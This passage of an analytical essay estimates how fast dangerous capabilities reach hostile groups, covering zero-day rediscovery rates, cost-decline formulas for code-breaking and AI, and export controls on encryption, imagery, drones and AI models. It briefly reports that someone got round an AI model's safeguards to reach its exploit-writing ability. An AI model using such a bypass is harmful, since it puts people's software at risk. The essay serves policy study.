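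Both numbers count flaws that became public. They leave out flaws that a rival agency has found and kept secret, which are the ones an intelligence agency would most like to know about. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this criticism, and Ablon and Bogart concede that comparing with what the public knows is a weak substitute for comparing with what a rival knows. Buckeye's private zero-day would not have appeared in data like theirs until 2019.

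### Higher rates in public bug reports

A second study from the same year, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), found that people rediscover flaws more often. It counted how many flaws at least two different parties had reported to the software maker before the patch came out. For most of the software, it included only flaws rated high or critical.

| Software | Flaws | Reported more than once | Share |
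|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone system) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The low figure for OpenSSL may be due to poor records. Heartbleed, a flaw in that library, went unnoticed for years until two teams found it within days of each other, yet OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

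These are the corrected figures. The first version, from July 2017, had higher rates for both browsers because some of the duplicates came from a single source, such as Google's automatic testing system. Herr and colleagues also combined those rates with an estimate of the NSA's stockpile, and suggested that rediscovery of the American government's secret flaws might account for up to one-third of all zero-day vulnerabilities seen in use each year. They sensibly dropped that calculation in the October revision, because nobody outside government knows what the stockpile contains.

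The gap between the two studies is widest in the first few months. Within three months, people had rediscovered 9.5 percent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 percent of the Android ones, compared with 0.87 percent of BUSBY's flaws within 90 days. Herr and colleagues think RAND's rate is too low, and they point out that its dataset is small and that nobody can check it because it is secret.

But the studies also looked at different kinds of flaws. The second study covered only flaws that somebody had found and chosen to report, so its sample leans towards flaws that are easy to find. BUSBY's flaws were ones that a skilled team had selected to build exploits on. Figures from Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for bug reports, suggest that the kind of flaw affects how often people rediscover it. People rediscovered 16.9 percent of the most serious flaws in its data, against 28.1 and 25.8 percent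 in the next two categories.

The second study also has a bias in the other direction. People have little reason to report a flaw once it is patched, so the study's count stops after weeks or months, whereas an agency may keep a flaw secret for years. The Shadow Brokers' leak allows one direct check on government exploits. Of five serious flaws in it, someone else had already found one, which the software's maker had patched. That is 20 percent, but the researchers warn that five flaws are too few to show much.

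RAND's data are the better guide to exploits that an intelligence agency has built and kept secret, though the 5.76 percent figure is best read as a low estimate. The rates from public reports are more useful for ordinary flaws in popular software.

### Fifty hoarded flaws

Even a low yearly risk adds up across a stockpile. Suppose an agency holds 50 secret flaws, and outsiders have a 5.76 percent chance of finding and publishing each one within a year. Suppose also that finding one flaw doesn't change the chance of finding another.

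1. The chance that a given flaw stays secret for the year is 1 − 0.0576 = 0.9424.
2. The chance that all 50 stay secret is 0.9424 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 0.05.
3. The chance that outsiders find at least one is therefore about 95 percent.

At the 12.7 percent rate from the public reports, the agency's chance of losing at least one flaw is 99.9 percent. The dispute between the two studies therefore hardly affects whether the agency will lose a flaw, but the higher rate roughly doubles the expected loss, from about three flaws a year to six.

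An agency may not mind losing three exploits, since BUSBY's developers needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, although finding the flaw usually took longer. The public may mind more, because the flaws were in widely used software and hostile groups may have found them before they became public.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that when one flaw becomes public, others rush to search the same piece of code. Suppose the 50 flaws sit in ten groups of five, and all five in a group become known as soon as anyone finds one. The expected loss is still about three flaws a year, but the chance of losing any in a given year falls from 95 to 45 percent. The agency would have more years without losses, but in any year when it lost one flaw, it would lose at least five.

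Theft is the extreme case, because one person can take a whole collection in an afternoon. Neither study estimated that risk, and none of the exploit developers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed believed that a leak had ever made one of their exploits unusable. Leaving aside the Shadow Brokers' theft, EternalBlue had about a 26 percent chance of becoming public through rediscovery within five years at a yearly risk of 5.76 percent, and about a 52 percent chance at the constant risk behind the 6.9-year mean.

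## Prices, and how a falling cost sets the date

A group that can't steal an exploit, a drone or a satellite picture may still be able to buy one. If the price is too high, the group has to wait for it to fall. When the price falls at a steady rate, the wait is easy to calculate.

Suppose a capability costs *C* today, a group can spend *B*, and the cost falls by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years the cost is *C*/*g*^*t*. The group can afford the capability when that equals *B*, which happens after

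*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*g*) years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If *C* is $100 million and *B* is $1 million, the cost has to fall 100-fold. At *g* = 3 that takes about 4.2 years (4.61 divided by 1.10), and at *g* = 13 about 1.8 years.

A wrong guess about the group's budget changes the date less than a wrong guess about how fast the cost falls. A group with $100,000 instead of $1 million waits another 2.1 years at *g* = 3 and 0.9 years at *g* = 13. At *g* = 1.4, which is typical of computer hardware, the 100-fold fall takes more than 13 years.

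The formula assumes that somebody will sell the product, that it stays the same, and that the group wants it as soon as the group can pay. Code-breaking comes closest to meeting these conditions because its main cost is computing and anyone can buy computers.

### Trying every key

In 1977 the American government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with 2^56 possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. The simplest attack is to try every key. Diffie and Hellman estimated the same year that a $20 million machine could do this in a day, but the government's standards bureau thought their estimate was far too optimistic.

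In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second, so trying every key would have taken nine days. In 2006 German researchers built a machine about half as fast for roughly $10,000.

To test the formula fairly, *g* has to come from somewhere other than these machines. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite a finding that the chips used for AI doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, which makes *g* about 1.41. Allowing for the German machine's lower speed, the cost of the search had to fall 12.5-fold from 1998. The formula gives 7.3 years, or late 2005, which is very close. (If performance per dollar had doubled every 18 months, another common rule of thumb, the date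 would have been about the start of 2004.)

The formula does badly when it starts from the 1977 estimate. It predicts a nine-day machine for $250,000 in 1983, fifteen years before anyone outside government is known to have built one. Diffie and Hellman's figure may have been too low. Also, hardly anyone outside government had a reason to spend that much on reading DES messages, and the Foundation did so mainly to prove that the cipher was unsafe. A falling price sets the earliest likely date, but the actual date also depends on whether someone wants to pay.

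### Factoring records

Breaking RSA means splitting a public number into its two secret primes. In 1999, a large group completed the first public factoring of a 512-bit number. The work took from January to August, including nine days on a Cray supercomputer for the final stages, according to *Integer factorization records*. *Factoring as a Service* reports that by 2015 Valenta and colleagues could factor a number that size in under four hours for $75 on rented Amazon computers.

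A later result can still cost more. Heinrichs and Januszewski, in *cuda-mpqs*, describe factoring the same 512-bit number in July 2026 using about 701 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time. At $3.40 per GPU-hour, a plausible rental price in 2026, that is about $2,400. They used the quadratic sieve, an older method that is slower for numbers of this size. A price series for code-breaking therefore has to follow the cheapest known method, which the newest demonstration may not use.

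For larger numbers, the record had been 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) reports that factoring that number took about 2,700 core-years (one core-year is one processor core running for a year) on tens of thousands of machines. The record was broken twice in September 2026. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition first factored an 862-bit number (Cook, *New RSA number factored*). Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, factored an 896-bit number with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

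*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the second job, factoring an 896-bit number, took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which is equivalent to about 1,100 GPUs running continuously. Renting them at $3.40 an hour each would have cost about $900,000, though Weis used machines that were otherwise idle. The 2020 record, for an 829-bit number, would have cost about $950,000 at an assumed 4 cents per core-hour. By the standard formula for the best public factoring method, the 896-bit number was 6.7 times as hard to factor. On those assumptions, the cost of the same amount of factoring fell by a factor of about 1.3 a year.

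Yet the factoring record stood for six years and was then broken twice in 16 days, and hardware prices don't change that abruptly. Capable GPUs had existed for years, but somebody had to rewrite the factoring software to run well on them. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that AI agents did much of that work in both cases. Skilled programming seems to be what became cheap in 2026, and a price series for computing doesn't include it.

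Ivezic also reports Weis's view that many organisations with large numbers of GPUs could now break 1024-bit keys. By the same standard formula, that is about 30 times as hard as the 896-bit job and would cost roughly $27 million in rent. If hardware is the only thing that improves, a gang with $1 million would have to wait until about 2036. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous tracking site, estimates that the 2048-bit keys now in general use are about 35 billion times as hard to break as the September record, and the standard formula gives the same figure. At *g* = 1.41, a budget that could pay for the September record would be enough to break a 2048-bit key after 70 years.

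### The discoveries of late 2026

That 70-year estimate assumes that nobody finds a better method. At the start of December 2026, a discovery showed how weak that assumption can be, although it apparently concerns a different kind of encryption.

On 2 December the NSA told operators of American national-security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, codes designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reported that AI companies had warned the government privately. The next day OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies backed the call in a joint statement (ABC News, *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026).

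The fullest official account came on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) published a statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and don't affect the American government's post-quantum standards. The companies say the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public. They are keeping their methods secret and plan to finish moving their own systems to the new codes in the first half of 2027.

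The New York Times then reported that the weakness was in elliptic curve cryptography, a kind of public-key encryption that protects web browsing, messaging and banking apps. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October and that OpenAI replicated the finding in November. Tangermann's earlier headline, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (2026), went further than the NSA, which spoke only of discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems".

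Outsiders cannot estimate what the attack costs while the method is secret. "Not an immediate threat" could mean that it is still expensive to run, or only that nobody hostile is known to have it. A new method can cut the cost of breaking a code enormously in one step, and earlier prices would not predict the drop. The reported gap of about a month between the two companies is far shorter than the years between GCHQ's invention of public-key encryption and its reinvention by outsiders. The short gap would be weaker evidence of independent discovery if OpenAI knew there was something to find.

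Finding a new attack also costs money. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, notes that Anthropic spent $100,000 on an earlier search with its model Claude Mythos Preview. In *28th July 2026*, Willison (2026) says that search found flaws in HAWK, a digital-signature scheme, and in a deliberately weakened version of the cipher AES, with no practical effect on today's systems. He also notes that OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each of ten open mathematical problems that a model solved, but didn't reveal how many other problems it had paid to attempt without success. If each search costs $2,000 and nine in ten fail, the average cost per discovery is $20,000.

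People confused the December discovery with four papers Anthropic published on 30 November. One of them describes a way for a quantum computer to attack the new post-quantum codes. The attack would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe (Martin 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later, so a fall in the cost of breaking encryption matters for messages sent today, even if it is years away. If breaking the encryption becomes affordable in eight years, a secret that has to last ten is already at risk.

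### Satellite pictures and drones

The price of satellite pictures has fallen much more slowly than the price of computing. A new 1-metre picture from IKONOS cost roughly $20 to $30 per square kilometre around 2000, and by 2023 resellers offered new pictures at least as sharp for about $7. The price fell 5 or 6 percent a year, and at that rate it would take more than 70 years to fall 100-fold.

Militants got their pictures from Google Earth instead. In 2004 a subscription to its predecessor cost $70 a year. Google bought the company that made it that October, cut the price to $30, and made the basic version free the following summer. Any militia could have paid $70, so the savings can't have mattered much. Free access probably mattered because it made the program famous and let people use it without a credit card.

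The formula fails for drones in the case of Aum Shinrikyo, the richest group. Its fortune of more than $1.5 billion would have paid for several hundred Predators at about $4 million each. Because *B* is larger than *C*, the formula gives a negative wait, but nobody would have sold the cult a Predator.

Small drones are a better test. In the mid-2000s the US Army paid about $35,000 for each Raven, a hand-launched scout drone. In 2013 a DJI Phantom cost $679, or about $1,100 with a good camera. With the camera included, the price fell 32-fold in about eight years, or by a factor of 1.5 a year. This overstates the real fall, because a Raven could fly for an hour or more and a Phantom for about 15 minutes.

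The lower price meant a group could afford to lose more drones. If Islamic State had lost one in each of the 60 to 100 attacks it made in a month, replacing them would have cost at most $110,000 for Phantoms, but $2 million to $3.5 million for Ravens. The group could perhaps have found the money for Ravens, but it would have had to choose its targets far more carefully. For a campaign, *C* is the total cost, including losses.

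### Why dearer exploits still reach criminals

Brokers' offers for new exploits have risen. A price list in Forbes in 2012 gave $100,000 to $250,000 for an iPhone exploit. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for a set of exploits that could take over an iPhone without the owner touching anything. The year before, Operation Zero, the Russian firm that bought from Peter Williams, had advertised up to $20 million. Crowdfense's top price is 28 times the top of the 2012 range, a rise of about 32 percent a year.

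When a price rises, *g* is below 1, and the formula implies that anyone who can't pay today will never be able to. Yet thieves were using Coruna, the elaborate iPhone hacking kit, by the end of 2025.

Part of the explanation is that Apple kept improving the iPhone's defences, so a 2024 exploit has to do much more than a 2012 one. The published prices are also advertisements for the rarest exploits, and few sellers are likely to be paid that much. Williams received about $1.3 million for eight components, or about $160,000 each.

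The price of an individual exploit falls over time, even as the price of the newest exploits rises. It may cost millions while only one buyer has it, much less once a patch is out, and nothing after somebody publishes it, as happened with EternalBlue. The dates that matter for criminals are when the exploit is patched, resold and leaked, and a price list for new exploits doesn't include those dates.

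### Training a model and using one

A developer pays once to train an AI model, and somebody then pays for computing every time it is used. A group that can rent or download a model pays only to use it, so the training cost matters only to groups that want to build their own.

Pilz and colleagues give two examples of falling training costs. Training a program to label photographs in a standard test with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021, so *g* was about 3.8. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, which means *g* was about 3.2.

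Such costs fall because chips give more operations per dollar and because better methods need fewer operations, which researchers call *algorithmic efficiency*. Between 2012 and 2022, better image-recognition methods cut the number of operations needed by half every nine months, or by a factor of 2.5 a year. Multiplying this by the yearly hardware gain of 1.41 gives a combined factor of 3.6, close to the 3.8 in the photograph example.

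Recent estimates of the gain in algorithmic efficiency are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about sixfold a year. With the same hardware trend, the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance would fall about 8.5-fold a year, dropping from $100 million to $1 million in just over two years. That cost covers only computing. The group would also need data and people who can manage a large training run, and Pilz and colleagues warn that having the chips doesn't guarantee a powerful model.

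The cost of use has fallen faster still. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year, so the rate varies widely between tasks.

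Earlier estimates vary just as widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists yearly price falls of 3.23-fold and 24.5-fold on two sets of mathematics problems, and another study's range of 10-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance. A 100-fold fall would take almost four years at the lowest rate and eight months at the highest. Benchmarks probably exaggerate the fall somewhat, because developers can train a small model to do well on a familiar kind of test without making it equally good at other tasks.

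The table compares the rates. Those for factoring, pictures and small drones rest on approximate prices.

| What the buyer gets | Period | Yearly fall in cost | Time for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of all DES keys | 1998–2006 | 1.4-fold | 15 years |
| A fixed amount of factoring | 2020–2026 | 1.3-fold | 16 years |
| A new satellite picture | 2000–2023 | 1.05- to 1.07-fold | 70 to 100 years |
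| A small scout drone | mid-2000s–2013 | 1.5-fold | 11 years |
| The newest iPhone exploit | 2012–2024 | Price rose 1.3-fold | Never, at that trend |
| Training a model to a fixed level | 2017–2022 | 3.2- to 3.8-fold | 3.5 to 4 years |
| Using a model at a fixed score | Epoch AI's 2026 estimate | 13-fold | 1.8 years |

AI costs have fallen much faster than those of any of the older technologies, so a 15-year delay for drones is a poor guide to the delay for an AI model. Groups can also avoid the cost of training if a developer publishes a model's parameters or someone steals them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models that run on a single consumer GPU a year or less behind the frontier, about half the delay that the training formula gives.

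### Cheaper for everyone, including the leaders

Falling costs also help the richest developers. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more groups can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given amount of money buys more performance each year, so the biggest spenders reach levels that nobody had reached before.

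In their notation, performance is *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). The function *f*ₕ turns an investment *i* into a number of operations, and *f*ₐ turns those operations into performance. Both functions improve over time, which shifts the curve of performance against investment up and to the left. A given level of performance then requires less investment, and a given investment yields more performance.

Take a leader that spends $100 million and a small group that spends $1 million, with costs falling threefold a year. After 4.2 years the group can train what the leader has today. If the leader's budget hasn't changed, it still has 100 times as much computing as the group. But leaders' budgets are growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on computing is rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If the leader's training budget tripled each year, the gap would be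 10,000-fold by the time the group caught up with the old model. (Epoch AI's figures include the cost of serving customers, so training budgets may be growing more slowly.)

Whether a growing lead protects anyone depends on the capability. For some tasks, the leader gains little by being further ahead. A machine that finds a DES key in a day can read the same message as one that needs nine days. But in hacking, a stronger model might find and fix flaws before a weaker one can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues suggest using the time between the leaders' discovery of a capability and everyone else's to build such defences, though they doubt this would work in biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

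The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found will show how long that interval is. Suppose finding them cost 100 times what a criminal group can spend. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, the group could afford the same search in autumn 2028. If it falls threefold a year, the group could afford it in early 2031. According to *Is RSA broken?*, American standards are due to discourage the older public-key codes in 2030 and forbid them in 2035.

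## Export controls and other restrictions, before and after

A falling price helps buyers only if someone is free to sell to them. Governments have tried to slow the spread of capabilities with *export controls*, which restrict selling or sending a technology abroad. They have also capped the quality of what companies sell, bought up the supply and punished dealers. Each change in these rules is a rough test of whether they worked. If a rule was holding a capability back, more people should get that capability once the rule is lifted, unless they could already get it elsewhere.

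### Encryption on the munitions list

Until 1983, every export of American encryption needed its own State Department licence because the law classed encryption as a munition. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) concluded that the controls were meant only to delay a decline in how much foreign traffic intelligence agencies could read. Senior intelligence officials accepted that this decline would come in the long run.

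The government loosened the controls in stages. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes these stages up to 2001. The table's last column shows how long the Electronic Frontier Foundation's 1998 code-breaking machine would have taken to try every key at 90 billion keys a second.

| Year | What American firms could export fairly freely | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
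| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys | 12 seconds |
| 1996 | 56-bit keys, if the firm agreed to develop a way to recover users' keys within two years | 9 days |
| 1998 | 56-bit keys without that promise | 9 days |
| 2000 | Keys of any length, to private customers in all but seven countries | About 10^20 years for a 128-bit key |

Software firms responded by selling weaker versions abroad, such as a Netscape browser with 40-bit keys instead of the 128-bit keys available to Americans. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French student, found one of those 40-bit keys in eight days using the idle time of about 120 computers. The rules for quick approval also capped some public keys at 512 bits, a size that outsiders first factored in 1999. Many websites kept accepting such keys long after the rules ended, and in 2015 researchers showed how an attacker could trick browsers into using them.

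Foreigners who wanted stronger encryption could get PGP online from 1991. Prosecutors investigated its author, Philip Zimmermann, for three years and dropped the case on 11 January 1996, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* reports that the prosecutor gave no reason and emphasised that the law had not changed. By then PGP was available worldwide, so dropping the case can't have made much difference to who had it.

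The State Department also allowed the export of a book of encryption code but not of a diskette holding the same code. In 1997 volunteers in Europe took advantage of this gap by scanning the printed source code of a new version of PGP and correcting the scanning errors by hand.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, argued in court that requiring a license for source code was censorship. A federal appeals court agreed by two to one in May 1999, but withdrew the ruling that September so that more judges could rehear the case. The government issued new rules in January 2000, before those judges had decided, and the following month the Commerce Department reportedly told Bernstein that he could post his code. The lawsuit put pressure on the government, but no court struck down the controls in a final judgment.

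Foreign competition added to the pressure. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman et al., 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, 22 percent more than 18 months earlier. At least 167 used strong encryption. One of the firms it describes, Brokat in Germany, got into internet banking by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and ended up with half the European market. An industry group that opposed the controls paid for part of the survey, but a more serious limitation is that the survey didn't measure how many people used the products.

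After January 2000, strong encryption spread at different speeds depending on the product. Browser makers already had a strong version and could now offer it to everyone, so foreign web users caught up almost at once. Private email, however, hardly changed. By Zimmermann's account, PGP was still nearly the only way anyone encrypted it in 2001, so something other than the export rules was limiting email encryption.

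### Permission to photograph

In March 1994 the Clinton administration adopted a policy that let American companies build satellites with a resolution of about 1 metre and sell their images. Russian sellers were already offering 2-metre film pictures. The first American 1-metre satellite, IKONOS, reached orbit five and a half years later, after a launch failure. Design, finance and construction took up most of that time, so anyone who checked only the first year or two would have concluded that lifting the restriction had no effect.

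A later rule change is a much cleaner test, because the satellite it affected was already in orbit. GeoEye-1, launched in 2008, could take pictures with a resolution of 41 centimetres, but its owner had to blur them to 50 centimetres for most customers. The government relaxed the limit in June 2014, and sharper pictures went on sale without a new launch. No foreign company was selling anything better than 50 centimetres at the time, so the rule delayed the extra detail by nearly six years, though few militants would have had a use for it.

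The 1994 policy also let the government order companies to stop taking or selling pictures of an area, a power known as *shutter control*. When the United States attacked Afghanistan in October 2001, the Pentagon's mapping agency instead paid the owner of IKONOS about $1.9 million a month for exclusive rights to its pictures of the war zone. The agency let the deal lapse after two months. The purchase probably worked for that short time, since nobody else was yet selling 1-metre satellite pictures. It visibly affected journalists, but there is no public sign that the Taliban had tried to buy any of the pictures.

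A 1996 US law, the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, forbids American companies to sell satellite pictures of Israel sharper than those on sale from foreign companies. From 1998 the limit on resolution was 2 metres. An analyst pointed out in an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2023) that no such limit protected the United States.

The law sets a test for when the limit should change, and the licensing office applied it in 2020. According to *Kyl-Bingaman Update* (Brothers, 2020), the office contacted 16 operators and resellers. Five sold pictures of Israel with a resolution finer than 2 metres, seven did not, and four gave no clear answer. The office obtained 12 samples and had two independent analyses done on each. The sharpest sample had a resolution of 0.4 metres, and the Commerce Department made that the new limit in July 2020, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *New Limits on Satellite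 Imaging of Israel*.

Brothers judged that the 2-metre limit had been effective while most imaging satellites needed an American licence. By 2020, 12 companies in eight foreign countries were operating satellites that could take more detailed pictures than the limit allowed, and American sellers could legally resell those pictures. Even an effective limit does not stop uses that need less detail. A 2-metre picture shows a building quite well, which was enough for the Gaza rocket crews who were using Google Earth by 2007.

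American companies have withheld satellite images of the Persian Gulf war since April 2026 at the government's request, according to Kelevitch's *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (2026). Planet restored its Middle East service in July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), but companies were still limiting images of the region on 2 December, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). American officials feared that Iran was using such images to target American bases.

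There is little public evidence that this has kept anything from Iran. The Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from any American company, and in September SatNews' *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026) pointed to a different supplier. Meanwhile, Iranian media were publishing satellite pictures of the damage. The Washington Post found 128 of them, checked 109 against a free European service, and counted at least 228 damaged structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. The request seems to have slowed reporters more than it limited what Iran could see, though American intelligence may know of Iranian orders that have not been made public.

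### Drones too big to sell

Seven industrial countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987, and it now has 35 members. They have agreed to refuse nearly all exports of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and they review smaller systems case by case. The American Reaper drone, which carries about 1,700 kilograms, falls in the strict category.

For years the United States refused to sell armed drones to almost any other country, including some models that the Missile Technology Control Regime would have let it sell. Jordan and the United Arab Emirates could not get American drones, so they bought Chinese ones. Turkey could not get them either. It armed its own Bayraktar TB2 in 2015 and later sold it to dozens of countries. These drones carried far less than 500 kilograms, so even a strict reading of the regime would not have ruled out their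 sale.

E-International Relations' *Kill Empowerment* argues that the restrictions helped China enter the market, and uses Nigeria as its example. Nigerian officers said in interviews that the United States had treated Boko Haram, the jihadist group they were fighting, as a domestic problem and had not brought in its most advanced equipment. Nigeria later bought Chinese Wing Loong drones. The article wrongly calls China a member of the regime, but its account of the buyers' reasons doesn't depend on that. In July 2020 the Trump administration stopped applying the strict category to large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour, partly because of Chinese and Israeli sales.

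All of these buyers were states. The regime did not cover either of the main ways armed groups got drones. A DJI Phantom is far below any of its thresholds, and Iran, which supplied Hezbollah and the Houthis, is not a member. There was therefore little reason to expect that lifting the American restriction in 2020 would affect armed groups, and it had no visible effect on them. The regime may have helped keep them from getting Predator-class aircraft, though it was not the only obstacle.

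### Exploits and the people who sell them

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that agree on which exports to control, added hacking tools to its lists. The members listed the equipment and software for creating, delivering and controlling "intrusion software", and the know-how for developing it, but not exploits as such. Each member then had to write these controls into its own law.

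The wording also covered security researchers, whom it was not meant to restrict. When the Commerce Department proposed an American version in 2015, researchers objected that they would need a licence to describe a flaw to a foreign software maker. That year Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal uncertainty. In 2017 the members added exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The American rule did not take effect until 2022.

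It is unclear whether the controls slowed the trade, because the trade is secret and nobody has a count of sales before and after 2013. The controls did give governments a way to act against sellers they knew about. Italy, for example, revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, a surveillance company, in 2016. The prices that brokers advertised kept rising, which could mean that controls had made exploits scarcer or only that phones had become harder to break into.

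In February 2026, the Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, a Russian broker, freezing any property it has in the United States and forbidding Americans to deal with it. Peter Williams, who sold the broker an American contractor's tools, had signed his last contract eight months earlier and was already breaking the law. Sanctions can't retrieve files that have already been copied, but they may make it harder for the broker to pay future insiders. That effect would be hard to observe because it would consist of thefts that didn't happen.

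### Chips, weights and a running service

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) traces how controls on AI began with hardware and later extended to models. In October 2022 the United States restricted the sale to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and it later extended the limits to countries that might pass chips on. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a broader rule that divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies had easy access, embargoed countries had almost none, and everyone else faced a cap. The rule also covered the parameters, or *weights*, of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect, so it provides no evidence about whether such controls work.

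The older chip controls survived in a looser form. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing sales to China case by case for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. It had previously refused such sales almost automatically. Chinese developers also had domestic chips, computers rented abroad and smuggled hardware, and American prosecutors have brought several smuggling cases. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The controls did not stop Chinese developers from building large models, but Moonshot might have built a better one sooner with as many chips as it wanted.

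Gangs and militias don't train frontier models, so chip controls affect them only indirectly. If the controls hold back Chinese developers who publish their models' weights, they also hold back everyone who downloads those weights.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed a new kind of restriction, telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to foreigners anywhere, including in the United States. The reported reason was that someone had found a way round the safeguards, which exposed the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write working exploits. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. Foreigners regained access to Fable on 1 July,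 with tighter safeguards.

Legal commentators called this the first use of export controls against access to a running model. Restricting access by nationality was a strange way to keep a dangerous ability from criminals, since a method of bypassing the safeguards works just as well for an American. The shutdown covered both Americans and foreigners for less than three weeks, but only because Anthropic couldn't comply more narrowly. Anyone could still use another company's model or an open-weight one. The episode was too short to show whether any attacker gave up, and it gave foreign governments a reason to look for other suppliers. France's president warned that Europeans could not build on models that somebody might turn off overnight.

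China's proposal of 16 October 2026 is nearly the opposite of the American approach. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft would require permission to export 23 AI technologies. Installing a restricted model abroad would need permission, but foreigners could still use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. The effect on groups outside China depends mostly on how readily Beijing grants the open-source licence. Little changes if approval is a formality, but if Beijing starts refusing it for the strongest models, the main free alternative to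 American services could fall further behind, although existing copies would remain in circulation.

### Did the controls buy years?

Woodward and Rogoyski write that the encryption controls "failed". The National Research Council found, while the controls were still in force, that they had had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption worldwide. The Council's argument is the best one for controls in general, because the Council accepted that anyone determined could get strong encryption and claimed that this mattered less than people thought.

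The committee reasoned that most people use whatever encryption comes built into the products they already have. American firms supplied more than half the world's information technology, and a government study in 1996 had found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. The long lists of foreign encryption products consisted mostly of separate programs, and some were poor. According to its manual, one British product accepted keys of a single character. The controls weakened the built-in encryption, which kept much ordinary traffic readable.

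Later events support this reasoning. Al-Qaeda's followers and drug gangs did not rush to adopt the strongest free program, and many used whatever was convenient. A control on the convenient product can therefore delay such groups even when a strong alternative is free to download. The blurred pictures from GeoEye-1 and the first years of the limit on satellite images of Israel also support this. In each case, a few companies supplied most of the market, and one government had power over them.

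The Commerce Department's yearly defences of the encryption controls show that advantage shrinking. In one edition, the department argued that the controls could be very effective because few countries could make sophisticated encryption. A year later, in 2001, it admitted that the number was growing, but it still thought the controls could work because most of the producers were friendly countries and a core group of companies supplied much of the world.

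### Or did they move the sales?

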